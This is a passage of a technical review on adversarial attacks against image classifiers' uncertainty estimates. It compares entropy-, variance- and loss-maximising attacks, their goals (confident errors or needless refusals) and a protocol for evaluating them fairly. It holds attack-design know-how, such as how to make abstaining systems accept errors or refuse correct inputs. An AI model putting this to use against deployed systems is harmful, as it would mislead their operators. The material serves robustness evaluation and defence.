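The evidence on whether uncertainty attacks transfer between models is indirect. Galil and El-Yaniv used substitute networks to attack the confidence of an ensemble of five networks. The attack did more damage when the substitutes had the same architecture as the target, but it also worked with different architectures. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* reports good transfer for attacks on a model's whole predicted distribution, but the models in those tests predicted wine quality on a numerical scale, with no classes to change. Dia and colleagues found that restricting changes to uncertain pixels did not seem to harm transfer much, but they chose how to change those pixels by raising a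 loss.

Entropy attacks may transfer less well than loss attacks. An entropy attack that stops just past the substitute's decision boundary leaves the image with almost no margin, so a slightly different boundary in the target could put it back in the correct class. A loss attack usually continues further into the wrong class. The variance attack may also transfer poorly because its direction depends on where the substitute has dropout layers, and the target may have them elsewhere or not at all. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

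### Three goals

An attacker may want a wrong answer, a wrong answer that the system accepts, or a needless refusal. The first two differ when a system can abstain, refusing to answer when it is too uncertain and perhaps passing the image to a person. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* similarly treats lowering uncertainty as an attack on a system's integrity, because people then trust answers they should doubt, and raising uncertainty as an attack on its availability, because people stop using its answers.

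The best attack can depend on the attacker's goal. Suppose a two-class classifier refuses any image whose entropy is above 0.5. It then answers only if its confidence is at least 80%, which requires a logit gap of at least about 1.39 in either direction. The attacker's budget lets it change the gap by up to 4. The loss attacker uses the whole budget, while the entropy attacker takes tiny steps and stops just after the first error.

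| Original gap (all correct and accepted) | After the loss attack | After the entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −2.5: wrong, accepted | Just below 0: wrong, refused |
| 2.0 | −2.0: wrong, accepted | Just below 0: wrong, refused |
| 2.5 | −1.5: wrong, accepted | Just below 0: wrong, refused |
| 3.0 | −1.0: wrong, refused | Just below 0: wrong, refused |
| 5.0 | 1.0: correct, refused | 1.0: correct, refused |
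| 6.0 | 2.0: correct, accepted | 2.0: correct, accepted |

Each attack makes the classifier wrong on four images, so their attack success rates are equal. The system accepts three of the errors from the loss attack and none from the entropy attack. It refuses two images after the loss attack and five after the entropy attack. The loss attack is therefore better for getting errors accepted, and the entropy attack is better for making the system refuse images it would otherwise have answered correctly.

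With two classes, this difference comes entirely from when the attacker stops. A loss attacker who stopped at the first error would end with the same images as the entropy attacker. An entropy attacker who switched to reducing uncertainty after the first error, as in variant B of Tuna and colleagues, could reach the loss attacker's confident errors.

With more classes, the two attacks also push the prediction in different directions. Suppose a ten-class system refuses any image whose predicted probabilities have an entropy above 1.0. A loss attack might move probability from the correct class to the runner-up while the other eight classes stay near zero. The entropy then peaks at about 0.69, where the two classes tie, so the system never refuses the image. An entropy attack might instead lower the correct class's probability to 0.6 and spread the rest evenly over the other nine. The entropy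 is then 1.55, so the system refuses an image that it still classifies correctly. This counts as a failure in the attack success rate, even though an attacker who wanted a refusal has succeeded.

Such attacks can stop a system from doing useful work. In *ConfGuard* (2026), an attack designed to cause refusals made an industrial maintenance monitor refuse 96.1% of queries, though so many refusals would alert the operator.

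Other people can cause needless refusals without changing an image. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes earlier attacks that tamper with training data so that the system sends many inputs to costly human review. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) considers a dishonest institution that makes its own model uncertain about particular people to justify turning them away. Both have the same outcome as an uncertainty-maximising attack, but they give no evidence about which changes to an image work best.

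### Uncertainty after a loss-maximising attack

Whether a system would refuse the misclassified images from a loss attack depends on how far the attack goes. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* describes an attack that pushes the average prediction towards the most likely wrong class. The variance between runs rises until the prediction changes, then falls as the runs agree on the wrong class. An attacker who stops at the first misclassified image therefore gets a more uncertain image than one who continues.

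Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, found that strong attacks often end in the second stage. They used PGD on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and compared error rates at different levels of entropy. The error rate was low for ordinary images with low entropy, but high for attacked images even when the entropy was very low.

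They also compared seven kinds of attack, at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, and found that those with a higher final loss tended to leave lower entropy. The few that left high entropy had a low final loss. Part of this correlation comes from using the loss to measure an attack's strength, because with two classes a higher loss always means lower entropy once the prediction is wrong. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than the low-entropy errors themselves.

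Results from FGSM and PGD support the two-stage description. Schweighofer and colleagues attacked one network with a budget of 8/255 and kept only the images whose classification changed from correct to wrong. They then measured entropy for that network and for the average of an ensemble of ten.

| Attack on one network | Entropy of the attacked network | Entropy of the ensemble average |
|---|---|---|
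| FGSM | Rises | Rises more clearly |
| PGD | Falls | Rises slightly |

FGSM takes only one step, so it may leave many images near the boundary, while PGD can move them far into a wrong class. The attack doesn't use the other ensemble members, so they may disagree with the attacked network's confident error. After PGD, measures of disagreement best separated attacked images from originals, while the attacked network's own entropy did worse than chance. These results might change if the attacker took the gradient through the whole ensemble. Schweighofer and colleagues expect broadly similar results but didn't test this.

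High entropy after a loss-maximising attack can also mean that the attack worked badly. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, classifiers trained by reinforcement learning kept higher entropy under attack than ordinarily trained ones. The cosine similarity between successive PGD gradients, where 1 means the same direction, was about 0.8 on the ordinary classifier but about −0.2 on the reinforcement-learning classifier, so successive steps on the latter partly undid each other.

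The table gives the accuracy of the two CIFAR-10 classifiers under several attacks. APGD-CE is AutoAttack's adaptive version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, and Square Attack uses only the classifier's outputs.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| APGD-CE | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Square Attack | 11.60% | 11.96% |

The large advantage under PGD almost disappears under the other two attacks. The higher entropy may therefore occur because PGD failed to push images far into a wrong class, rather than because the classifier recognises its own errors well. Measuring entropy on adversarial images that were made against the ordinary classifier and also fool this one would help to separate these explanations.

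### Attacks on uncertainty alone

Some attackers try to distort uncertainty without causing any errors. Galil and El-Yaniv's ACE (attack on confidence estimation) lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises the confidence of wrong ones. It takes one sign step of size ε. If the step changes the predicted class, the attacker halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times, and leaves the image unchanged if every attempt fails. On correctly classified images, ACE is therefore an uncertainty-maximising attack with a misclassification rate of zero by design.

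To measure the damage, Galil and El-Yaniv rank the images by confidence and suppose the system answers only the most confident share of them. They calculate the error rate for every possible share and average the results. If the ranking is random, this average equals the classifier's ordinary error rate. The table shows black-box attacks on ImageNet with ε = 0.005, or about 1.3 levels on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

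| Target | Substitute networks | Ordinary error rate | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | ResNet50 | 22.3% | 6.9% | 18.5% |
| ResNet50 | ResNet50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50 networks | Other architectures | 22.4% | 6.4% | 18.2% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50 networks | ResNet50 | 22.4% | 6.4% | 27.9% |

When the substitutes matched the target, ranking images by confidence became worse than ranking them at random, though no predicted class had changed. A white-box attack with the same budget was stronger still, and after it almost all of EfficientNetB0's most confident 20% of predictions were wrong. This is close to the worst possible result, because the network misclassified only 22.3% of the images in total. Ordinary adversarial training gave little protection.

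An attacker using ACE needs to know which predictions are correct. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that this is a weakness for large attacks, and suggest that the attacker could use another accurate model in place of the true labels.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* defines attacks that raise and lower uncertainty, but tests only those that lower it. The researchers ran 150 PGD steps on CIFAR-10 classifiers with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. One attack directly reduced the variance between runs, and another pushed all the runs towards the class that the average already predicted. Neither reduced accuracy. At 8/255, the variance fell to around $10^{-6}$ for ensembles and $10^{-4}$ for networks trained with dropout.

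The researchers conclude that ensembles were the least robust method they tested, while Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than single networks. The two experiments measured different things. ACE targets the ranking of images by uncertainty, which a large fall in variance may not change. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, however, lowering uncertainty on the unfamiliar ones eventually reversed the ranking, so the classifiers refused familiar images first.

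Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, also keep the predicted class fixed, but aim to make confidence a poor guide to accuracy. Their underconfidence attack reduces the gap between the probabilities of the predicted class and the runner-up. Their overconfidence attack raises the probability of the predicted class. A third attack makes correct predictions underconfident and wrong ones overconfident, and a fourth moves each prediction towards a random level of confidence. They tested black-box versions based on Square Attack and white-box versions based on PGD, on convolutional networks and vision transformers. They found that the attacks could severely distort confidence with few queries.

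They also prove an upper limit on the calibration error. If a classifier with $K$ classes has accuracy $q$, the worst case gives every correct prediction a confidence of $1/K$ and every wrong prediction a confidence of 1. The calibration error is then

$$q\Big(1-\frac1K\Big) + (1-q) = 1-\frac{q}{K}$$

For ten classes and 80% accuracy, this calibration error is 0.92. The underconfidence objective needn't produce an error that large, because it reaches its minimum whenever the top two classes tie. If both have a probability of 0.5, the calibration error is only 0.60 and the entropy of each correct prediction is 0.69. An attacker who wants the system to refuse images may therefore do better by raising entropy, which can reach 2.30 with ten classes.

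*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* pairs the attack mentioned earlier, which raises entropy on handwritten digits, with one that lowers entropy on images of letters. The target was a small Bayesian neural network not trained on letters. Raising entropy was easier than lowering it, but with a Euclidean distance budget of 0.5, either attack nearly removed the difference in entropy between letters and digits.

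The researchers then took a test set of half digits and half letters, kept the images with the lowest entropy, and measured accuracy on them, varying the share they kept. Before the attack, the kept images were mostly digits and accuracy was high. After the attack, accuracy fell sharply at every share. Because the researchers attacked both digits and letters, this fall doesn't show how much damage raising entropy would do by itself.

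## Measuring success fairly

If the attacker just wants errors, a fair comparison gives both attacks the same images, limits and computing power, so that they differ only in whether they maximise uncertainty or loss. Published tests often fall short. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) list three recurring faults: researchers test attacks on different networks with different measures, rely on rewritten code that nobody has checked against the original, and let some attacks use far more computation than others.

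### A protocol for the comparison

The evaluator first chooses the final predictor, such as one network with dropout off or the average of 100 dropout runs. The evaluator uses this predictor to select the images that are classified correctly before any attack, and later to count errors on the attacked images. Both attacks start from the same correctly classified images. If the predictor uses dropout, it needs enough runs that repeating the count hardly changes the result.

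Both attacks get the same norm and budget, and the evaluator checks that the finished images stay within the limit instead of assuming the attack code enforces it. If the attacker has to submit an ordinary 8-bit image file, the evaluator should round the pixels before counting errors. Rounding can move an image that is barely past the decision boundary back into its correct class. This is more likely to happen with an entropy attack that stops near the boundary than with a loss attack that continues past it.

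Next, the evaluator should tune the step length on images outside the test set. Using one step length for both attacks may be unfair because, with two classes and one network, entropy ascent crosses the boundary only when a step overshoots it, so an entropy attack may need longer steps than a loss attack. It is fairer to try the same number of settings for each attack and keep the setting that causes the most errors. The settings include the temperature, the number of steps and whether the attack starts from a random point. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn that such choices can change success rates by an order of magnitude, and recommend reporting all of them and how the evaluator chose them.

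Both attacks should also use the same numerical precision. Yu and colleagues put the largest rounding error at $2^{-10}$ for 16-bit arithmetic and $2^{-23}$ for 32-bit arithmetic, which is about 8,000 times smaller. An attack that runs in 16 bits to save time may therefore fail for purely numerical reasons.

### Equal computation

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allowed each implementation 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image. A limit on steps would have favoured attacks that make many passes per step. Under the same pass limit, the attacks compared in this report would get very different numbers of steps.

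| What the attacker follows | Passes per step | Steps within 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of one network | 2 | 1,000 |
| Entropy of one network | 2 | 1,000 |
| Loss of the average of 50 dropout runs | 100 | 20 |
| Variance of 50 dropout runs | 100 | 20 |
| Hybrid of variance and loss | 102 | 19 |

These figures leave out the passes that check the prediction. If an attacker uses those checks to decide when to stop, the figures should include them.

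Twenty steps may be too few for the variance attack to reach its best result. Carlini and colleagues argue that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000, and they recommend checking that doubling the steps does not cause more errors. An evaluator can therefore report one comparison with equal passes, to show which attack makes better use of limited computation, and another with enough steps for both attacks to level off, to show which finds more errors.

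Random restarts have to count towards the same limit on passes through the network. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest perturbations that any attack had found, with 100% as the best possible score. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the total change summed over all pixels, the original code for APGD (AutoAttack's adaptive version of PGD) scored 90.9%, while another library's version scored 26%. The second version used five random starts by default instead of one, and the extra starts used up passes that the original code spent looking for smaller perturbations.

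Loss attacks with the same name can use different losses. On ImageNet, with a limit on the change to each pixel, two versions of APGD scored 97% with the DLR loss and 39.1% with cross-entropy. The choice of loss may explain much of the gap. An uncertainty attack could therefore look strong or weak depending on which version an evaluator installed for comparison.

### A control for the dropout runs

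The variance attack computes its gradient through many dropout runs, which may give it an advantage over an ordinary loss attack when the final predictor also averages over dropout runs.

A control attack separates this advantage from any effect of raising the variance. It maximises the loss of the average prediction, $-\log \bar p_y$, over the same number of dropout runs as the variance attack, with the same random units switched off at each step. The two attacks use the same amount of computation per step and differ only in the quantity they increase.

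Suppose the ordinary loss attack succeeds on 60% of images, the control, which raises the loss averaged over dropout runs, on 72%, and the variance attack on 70%. Comparing only the two attacks would make following the variance seem 10 points better than raising the loss. Given the control's 72%, the gain appears to come from averaging over dropout runs, and following the variance is slightly worse than following the loss.

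### Last step, any step and several restarts

An attack produces a path of images, and the success rate depends on which of them the evaluator counts. The table shows invented paths for an entropy attack on five images, with two runs of four steps for each image. R means the network was right after that step, and W means it was wrong.

| Image | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R R W W | R W W W |
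| 2 | R W R R | R R W R |
| 3 | R W W R | R R R R |
| 4 | R R R R | R R R W |
| 5 | R R R R | R R R R |

| What counts as success | Images broken | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at the last step of the first run | 1 | 20% |
| Wrong at the last step of either run | 1, 4 | 40% |
| Wrong at any step of the first run | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| Wrong at any step of either run | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 80% |

A loss attack tends to keep an image in the wrong class once it gets there, so its success rate depends less on whether success is counted at the last step or at any step. If one run of the loss attack broke two of the five images and kept them broken, its success rate would be 40% by either rule. That would be higher than the 20% for one run of the entropy attack at the last step, but lower than its 60% at any step.

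Counting an attack as successful if any step fools the network is the better rule when the attacker can check the prediction and keep whichever image works. Many programs don't keep that image. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the network. They fix this with a wrapper around the attack that remembers the best image so far. The wrapper must choose that image by whether the network misclassifies it, not by how uncertain the network is.

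The any-step rule needs one more precaution when the predictor is random. Suppose an image never changes, but the network misclassifies it on 5% of single dropout runs. An evaluator who checks one run after each of 20 steps will see at least one error with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The evaluator should therefore use one set of dropout runs to choose which step's image to test, and a fresh set to count the error.

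A wrapper that counts passes can cause the same problem if it treats each dropout run as a separate prediction, because one unlucky run out of 50 may then count as a success. The wrapper should enclose the average of the 50 runs and count 50 passes for each prediction.

### Formulas for the success rate

Let $S$ be the set of $n$ originally correct images, $x'_i$ the image the attacker keeps for image $i$, and $\hat y$ the final predictor's answer. The attack success rate is

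$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x'_i) \ne y_i\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. If $A$ is the accuracy before the attack and $R$ is the robust accuracy, then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{A - R}{A} = 1 - \frac{R}{A}$$

AttackBench defines the success rate as $1 - R$, where $R$ is the network's accuracy after the attack. This is a share of all images, so it includes those the network misclassified before the attack. If an attack lowers accuracy from 60% to 30%, this definition gives a success rate of 70%, while counting only the images that were originally classified correctly gives 50%.

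The conversion works only if every image the network misclassified before the attack still counts as wrong afterwards. An uncertainty attack can correct some of the network's original mistakes. Suppose the network gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and the attack makes it misclassify 720 of those but also corrects 20 of the other 100. The measured robust accuracy is 20%, and the formula gives a success rate of 78% instead of the true 80%. Attacking only the images the network originally got right avoids this error.

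### Errors that the classifier accepts

If the classifier refuses images whose uncertainty $U$ is above a threshold $\tau$, an error matters only when the classifier accepts it. Let $S_\tau$ be the set of $m$ images that the classifier originally gets right and accepts. The accepted-error rate is

$$\text{AER}(\tau) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in S_\tau}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x'_i)\ne y_i \text{ and } U(x'_i)\le\tau\big]$$

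Replacing the condition in brackets with $U(x'_i) > \tau$ gives the rate of needless refusals. In the earlier example of six images and a threshold of 0.5, the loss attack had an accepted-error rate of 50% and a refusal rate of 33%, while the entropy attack had rates of 0% and 83%.

The denominator of the success rate should not depend on the attack. Some evaluations divide the number of accepted errors by the number of attacked images that the classifier accepts. An attack that made the classifier refuse 99 of 100 images and misclassify the one it accepted would then score 100%, although it got only one error past the classifier.

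The attacker's rule for saving images also changes, because the classifier may reject the first misclassified image on a path as too uncertain but accept a later one. For each path, the evaluator can record $u^*_i$, the lowest uncertainty of any misclassified image on it. Image $i$ then counts as an accepted error at every threshold from $u^*_i$ upwards, provided that the classifier also accepts the original image. One attack run therefore gives the rate of accepted errors at every threshold, although an attack designed for a particular threshold might achieve a higher rate there.

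The evaluator should set the threshold on unattacked images, before seeing the attack results. If the threshold were so strict that the classifier refused nearly every image, the classifier would accept almost no errors but would be useless. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting how the choice of threshold affects accuracy on ordinary images.

### Success at different budgets

A success rate measured at one budget may not hold at another. For each image, let $d_i$ be the size of the smallest perturbation the attack found that caused an error, or infinity if it found none. The success rate at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of images with $d_i \le \varepsilon$, and plotting it against $\varepsilon$ gives a curve. The table gives invented values of $d_i$, in brightness levels out of 255, for four images that the classifier originally got right.

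| Image | Entropy attack | Loss attack | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | No error found | 8 | 8 |

A study could make either attack look stronger by its choice of budget. At a budget of 3, the entropy attack succeeds on 25% of the images and the loss attack on 50%. At a budget of 6, the entropy attack succeeds on 75% and the loss attack on 50%. At a budget of 8, the entropy attack still succeeds on 75%, but the loss attack succeeds on 100%.

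The average of $d_i$ over successful attacks is also misleading. It is 4 for the entropy attack and 5.5 for the loss attack, but the entropy attack's average is lower partly because it failed on the hardest image. The median over all images counts failures as infinity, so an attack can't lower its median by failing. This median is the budget at which the attack breaks half of the images.

AttackBench uses the whole curve. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the budget at which the best known attack on each image has broken all of them, and let $F_a$ be the area under attack $a$'s robust-accuracy curve from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$. With $F_*$ as the area for the best known perturbations, the score is

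$$\frac{A\,\varepsilon_0 - F_a}{A\,\varepsilon_0 - F_*}$$

In the example, $A = 1$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 8$. Each area equals the average distance, counting each failure as 8, so the areas are 5 for the entropy attack, 5.5 for the loss attack and 4.75 for the better of the two. The scores are 0.92 for the entropy attack and 0.77 for the loss attack. The entropy attack scores higher because its average distance is smaller, even though the loss attack breaks more images at a budget of 8. The score suits comparisons with no particular budget in mind, but an attacker with a known budget should care about the success rate at that budget.

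The same benchmark shows why a comparison should not rely on FGSM alone. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on each pixel, FGSM scored 62.9% and the best version of BIM scored 94.6%.

Rankings of networks change with the budget as well. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran AutoAttack on 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks at ten budgets. When the budget limited Euclidean distance, 17 networks moved at least five places in the ranking. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) studies the same kind of change and warns that weak or badly configured attacks can greatly overstate a network's robustness.

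Finding $d_i$ takes more care with an uncertainty attack. A binary search saves time by trying a middle budget, then a smaller one if the attack succeeds or a larger one if it fails. This assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. But an entropy attack may cause an error at a budget of 4 and reach a correctly classified image with higher entropy at a budget of 8. The evaluator should instead try a fixed list of budgets and count an error at one budget as an error at every larger one, since an image within a budget of 4 is also within a budget of 8.

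### Comparing the attacks image by image

Both attacks target the same $n$ images. Let $b$ be the number that only the loss attack breaks and $c$ the number that only the uncertainty attack breaks. The loss attack's success rate minus the uncertainty attack's is $(b-c)/n$. Images that both attacks break, or that neither breaks, don't affect this difference.

McNemar's test asks whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than chance would explain. If neither attack were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. The exact test calculates how often $b+c$ tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts. For large counts, an approximation is

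$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 corresponds to a probability below 5%.

The table shows two invented comparisons with 1,000 images each. The success rates are the same in both.

| | Attacks mostly break the same images | Attacks often break different images |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks succeed | 735 | 600 |
| Only the loss attack succeeds | 25 | 160 |
| Only the uncertainty attack succeeds | 5 | 140 |
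| Neither succeeds | 235 | 100 |
| Success rates (loss, uncertainty) | 76%, 74% | 76%, 74% |
| Exact McNemar probability | 0.0003 | 0.27 |
| 95% interval for the difference | 0.9 to 3.1 points | −1.4 to 5.4 points |

A two-point gap is strong evidence in the first comparison but weak in the second. A test that treated the rates as coming from separate sets of 1,000 images would give a probability of about 0.30 in both cases. Readers can't run McNemar's test from the published success rates alone, so a study should report all four counts.

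The interval comes from

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

A confidence interval for the difference in success rates matters most when a study concludes that two attacks are equally good. If McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.27 and the interval includes a gap of 5 points, the data don't settle which attack is better. To support a claim that the attacks are equally good, a researcher could decide in advance that a gap below 2 points is unimportant, then show that the whole interval lies between −2 and 2 points.

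McNemar's test also applies to only one trained network. Retraining the same design from different random starting weights produces a different network and perhaps a different winning attack. Suppose the loss attack's lead on five such networks is 5, −2, 4, −1 and 4 points. The average lead is 2 points, but a 95% interval based on the variation between networks runs from −2 to 6. Pooling five tests of 1,000 images as 5,000 independent results would make the interval far too narrow, because the networks share the same images and each network affects all of its own results. For a claim about a training method, the fair sample size is the number of networks, which is five here.

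### What a second attack adds

Two attacks with equal success rates can break more images together than either does alone. Suppose each breaks 75% of the images, but only 60% are broken by both. Each then breaks 15% that the other misses, so an attacker who runs both and counts a success by either one breaks 90%. This combined result is called the union of the attacks.

That 15-point gain doesn't yet show that uncertainty helps, because a second run of the loss attack from new random starts would also break some new images. If $q_i$ is the chance that one run breaks image $i$, a second run adds on average

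$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)$$

to the success rate. Suppose half of the images always break and the other half break on half of the runs. One run succeeds on 75% of the images and two runs on 87.5%. If adding the uncertainty attack brings the total to 90%, only 2.5 of the 15 points come from changing the objective.

The second loss run must be a strong control. It needs random starts, because an attack on a fixed network that always starts from the original image would only repeat itself. It also needs the same number of passes as the variance attack. Twenty steps of the variance attack use 2,000 passes, which is enough for 20 more loss runs of 50 steps each. A different loss attack that uses a margin between logits is an even stronger control.

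AutoAttack is itself a union of four attacks: APGD on the cross-entropy loss, APGD on the DLR loss, FAB (which looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary), and Square Attack (which needs no gradients). If an uncertainty attack broke images that AutoAttack could not, and extra restarts of AutoAttack's own attacks also failed on them, that would be clear evidence that the uncertainty attack adds value.

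Scionis and colleagues used a procedure to divide a fixed number of passes between attacks. At each stage, it made the change that improved the AttackBench score most per extra pass. It could start a new attack, run a current one for longer, restart it from a random point or aim it at a particular wrong class. When the limit applied to each pixel and the total was 12,000 passes, the procedure spent 8,700 on random restarts and 3,200 on the first runs of four attacks. It added one of the four only at the largest of three totals, after restarts of the others had already received thousands of passes. This suggests that restarting an attack is a strong alternative to adding a new one, although these attacks were all loss-based or boundary-seeking.

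The researchers chose the mixture on 17 networks and tested it on 13 others. An evaluator should similarly choose which attacks to combine on one set of images and measure their union on another, or the gain will include some luck. The mixture matched or beat AutoAttack's score on 10 of the 13 new networks, but at AutoAttack's standard budget it matched or beat AutoAttack's robust accuracy on only five. The researchers had optimised the mixture for the whole curve, not for that budget.

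### Signs that a test has failed

A low success rate can mean that the network is robust or that the attack is broken. Several checks help distinguish the two for a loss attack, but some of them give the wrong result for an entropy attack.

| Change to the test | Working loss attack | Working entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the budget | Success does not fall | Entropy does not fall, but success may |
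| Remove the limit on the budget | Success approaches 100% | Entropy approaches its maximum, but success may level off |
| Double the number of steps | Loss and success hardly change | Entropy hardly changes, but last-step success may go up or down |
| Use many steps instead of one | More errors | Higher entropy, but perhaps fewer errors |

Carlini and colleagues point out that if an attacker with a very large budget can change each pixel by half of the brightness range, it can turn every image into the same plain grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, so if ten-class accuracy stays above about 10%, the loss attack has failed. An entropy attack with the same budget may stop at a nearly uniform prediction in which the correct class is still slightly ahead, so its success rate could level off at 60% even if the code is correct. The evaluator should check that the attack reaches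 high entropy, and not treat the remaining correct predictions as a sign of a bug.

An evaluator should plot both the errors and the quantity the attack is meant to increase. Pintor and colleagues flag an attack as unfinished if, in the last ten steps, its best loss so far improves by at least 1% of that loss's total range. The same rule works with entropy or variance in place of the loss.

They also look for gradients that are exactly zero and for losses that vary too much near the original image. To test the variation, they measure the loss at 100 random points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 and flag an average change of 10% or more. This test can reveal a predictor whose random choices make single gradients useless, a problem evaluators usually address by averaging gradients over several draws. With dropout, an evaluator can also switch off the same units on every run. If the loss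 attack still fails on this fixed network, randomness isn't the cause.

Another warning sign is an image that fools the network used to create it but not the final predictor. If this happens often when dropout is off during the attack and on when successes are counted, the attack is targeting the wrong predictor. A gradient-free attack, or a search through thousands of random perturbations, should also do worse than a working loss attack. An entropy attack that causes fewer errors than random search may be poorly suited to causing errors, but it has a fault if it raises entropy less than random search does.

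The most direct check is to plant an error and see whether the attack finds it. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) sample points around an image, some well inside the budget and others on its edge. They replace the network's last layer with one trained to put the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every edge point is an error within the budget. They then run the original attack on this altered network, and a random search to show how hard the planted errors are to find. Of 13 published evaluations of defences, 11 failed the test.

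The altered network in this test has only two classes. With two classes and one network, raising the entropy and raising the loss give the same sign steps until the first error, so an entropy attack that counts success at any step will pass whenever the matching loss attack does. Passing would rule out some coding faults, but it would not show how well the attack works with ten classes. A version of the test for this comparison would need at least three classes.

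Zimmermann and colleagues also adapt the test to classifiers that refuse suspicious images. In the first version, the planted errors are images that the classifier accepts. The second version reverses the refusal rule, so the attack has to find errors that the original classifier would refuse. An attack that ignores the refusal rule may pass the first version by luck, but is unlikely to pass both.

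Attack code needs this scrutiny even when the attack appears to succeed. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) warns that attacks designed to break a particular defence can contain bugs. An attack that exceeds the perturbation budget, or counts images the classifier already misclassified, will overstate the number of errors. Using separate code to recompute the distances and predictions from the saved images catches both faults.

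## Checking the finding that the two attacks succeed equally often

Tuna and colleagues concluded that attacks on uncertainty are "as powerful as" attacks on the loss, and that a hybrid of the two is stronger than either. The two attacks' success rates differ on all three datasets, though the uncertainty attack is sometimes ahead. The hybrid had the highest success rate on every dataset, but it also took longer steps and used about fifty times as much computation as the loss attack.

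### Networks, settings and results

They attacked one network each for MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). For the first two, they trained small convolutional networks. For CIFAR-10, they took VGG-A, an 11-layer network already trained on ImageNet, kept its convolutional layers fixed and retrained the last layers. VGG-A takes larger images, so they enlarged each photograph from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224. Because their computing power was limited, they used only about 54% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

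| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 99.05% | 91.15% | 88.78% |
| Images attacked (calculated) | 9,905 | 9,115 | about 4,794 |
| Budget ε | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.2/255 |
| Budget in brightness levels out of 255 | 38 | 13 | 0.2 |
| BIM steps | 10 of 0.2ε | 10 of 0.2ε | 5 of 0.3ε |

Each test set has 10,000 images, and the attacks targeted only those the network originally classified correctly, so the number of images attacked can be calculated from the network's accuracy. Every variance estimate used 50 dropout runs. The attack success rates were as follows.

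| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, loss | 47.34% | 59.40% | 70.83% |
| FGSM, uncertainty | 47.80% | 62.73% | 69.76% |
| BIM variant A, loss | 82.59% | 82.86% | 88.06% |
| BIM variant A, uncertainty | 75.68% | 84.71% | 85.57% |
| BIM variant B, uncertainty | 65.13% | 71.60% | 81.05% |
| BIM variant A, hybrid | 85.40% | 89.92% | 90.03% |

### Are the success rates similar?

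A rough test treats the two success rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, as if they came from separate sets of $n$ images. The standard error of the gap is then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For variant A on MNIST, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8259 \times 0.1741 + 0.7568 \times 0.2432}{9905}} = 0.0058$$

The gap is 0.0691, or 12 standard errors. Chance alone produces a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time.

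Both attacks targeted the same images, so McNemar's paired test is more appropriate. It needs $b$ and $c$, the numbers of images that only one attack broke, but the published tables contain only totals. These totals determine $b - c$ and limit $b + c$. On MNIST, the loss attack failed on 17.41% of the images and the uncertainty attack on 24.32%, so at most 41.73% of the images were broken by only one attack. Using this maximum for $b + c$ in $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$, the square root of McNemar's $\chi^2$, gives the smallest value the paired test could have produced. The table does the same for the other comparisons.

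| Comparison | Loss minus uncertainty | Gap in standard errors | Smallest possible paired value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A, MNIST | +6.91 points | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| Variant A, Fashion-MNIST | −1.85 points | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Variant A, CIFAR-10 | +2.49 points | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| FGSM, MNIST | −0.46 points | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| FGSM, Fashion-MNIST | −3.33 points | 4.6 | 3.6 |
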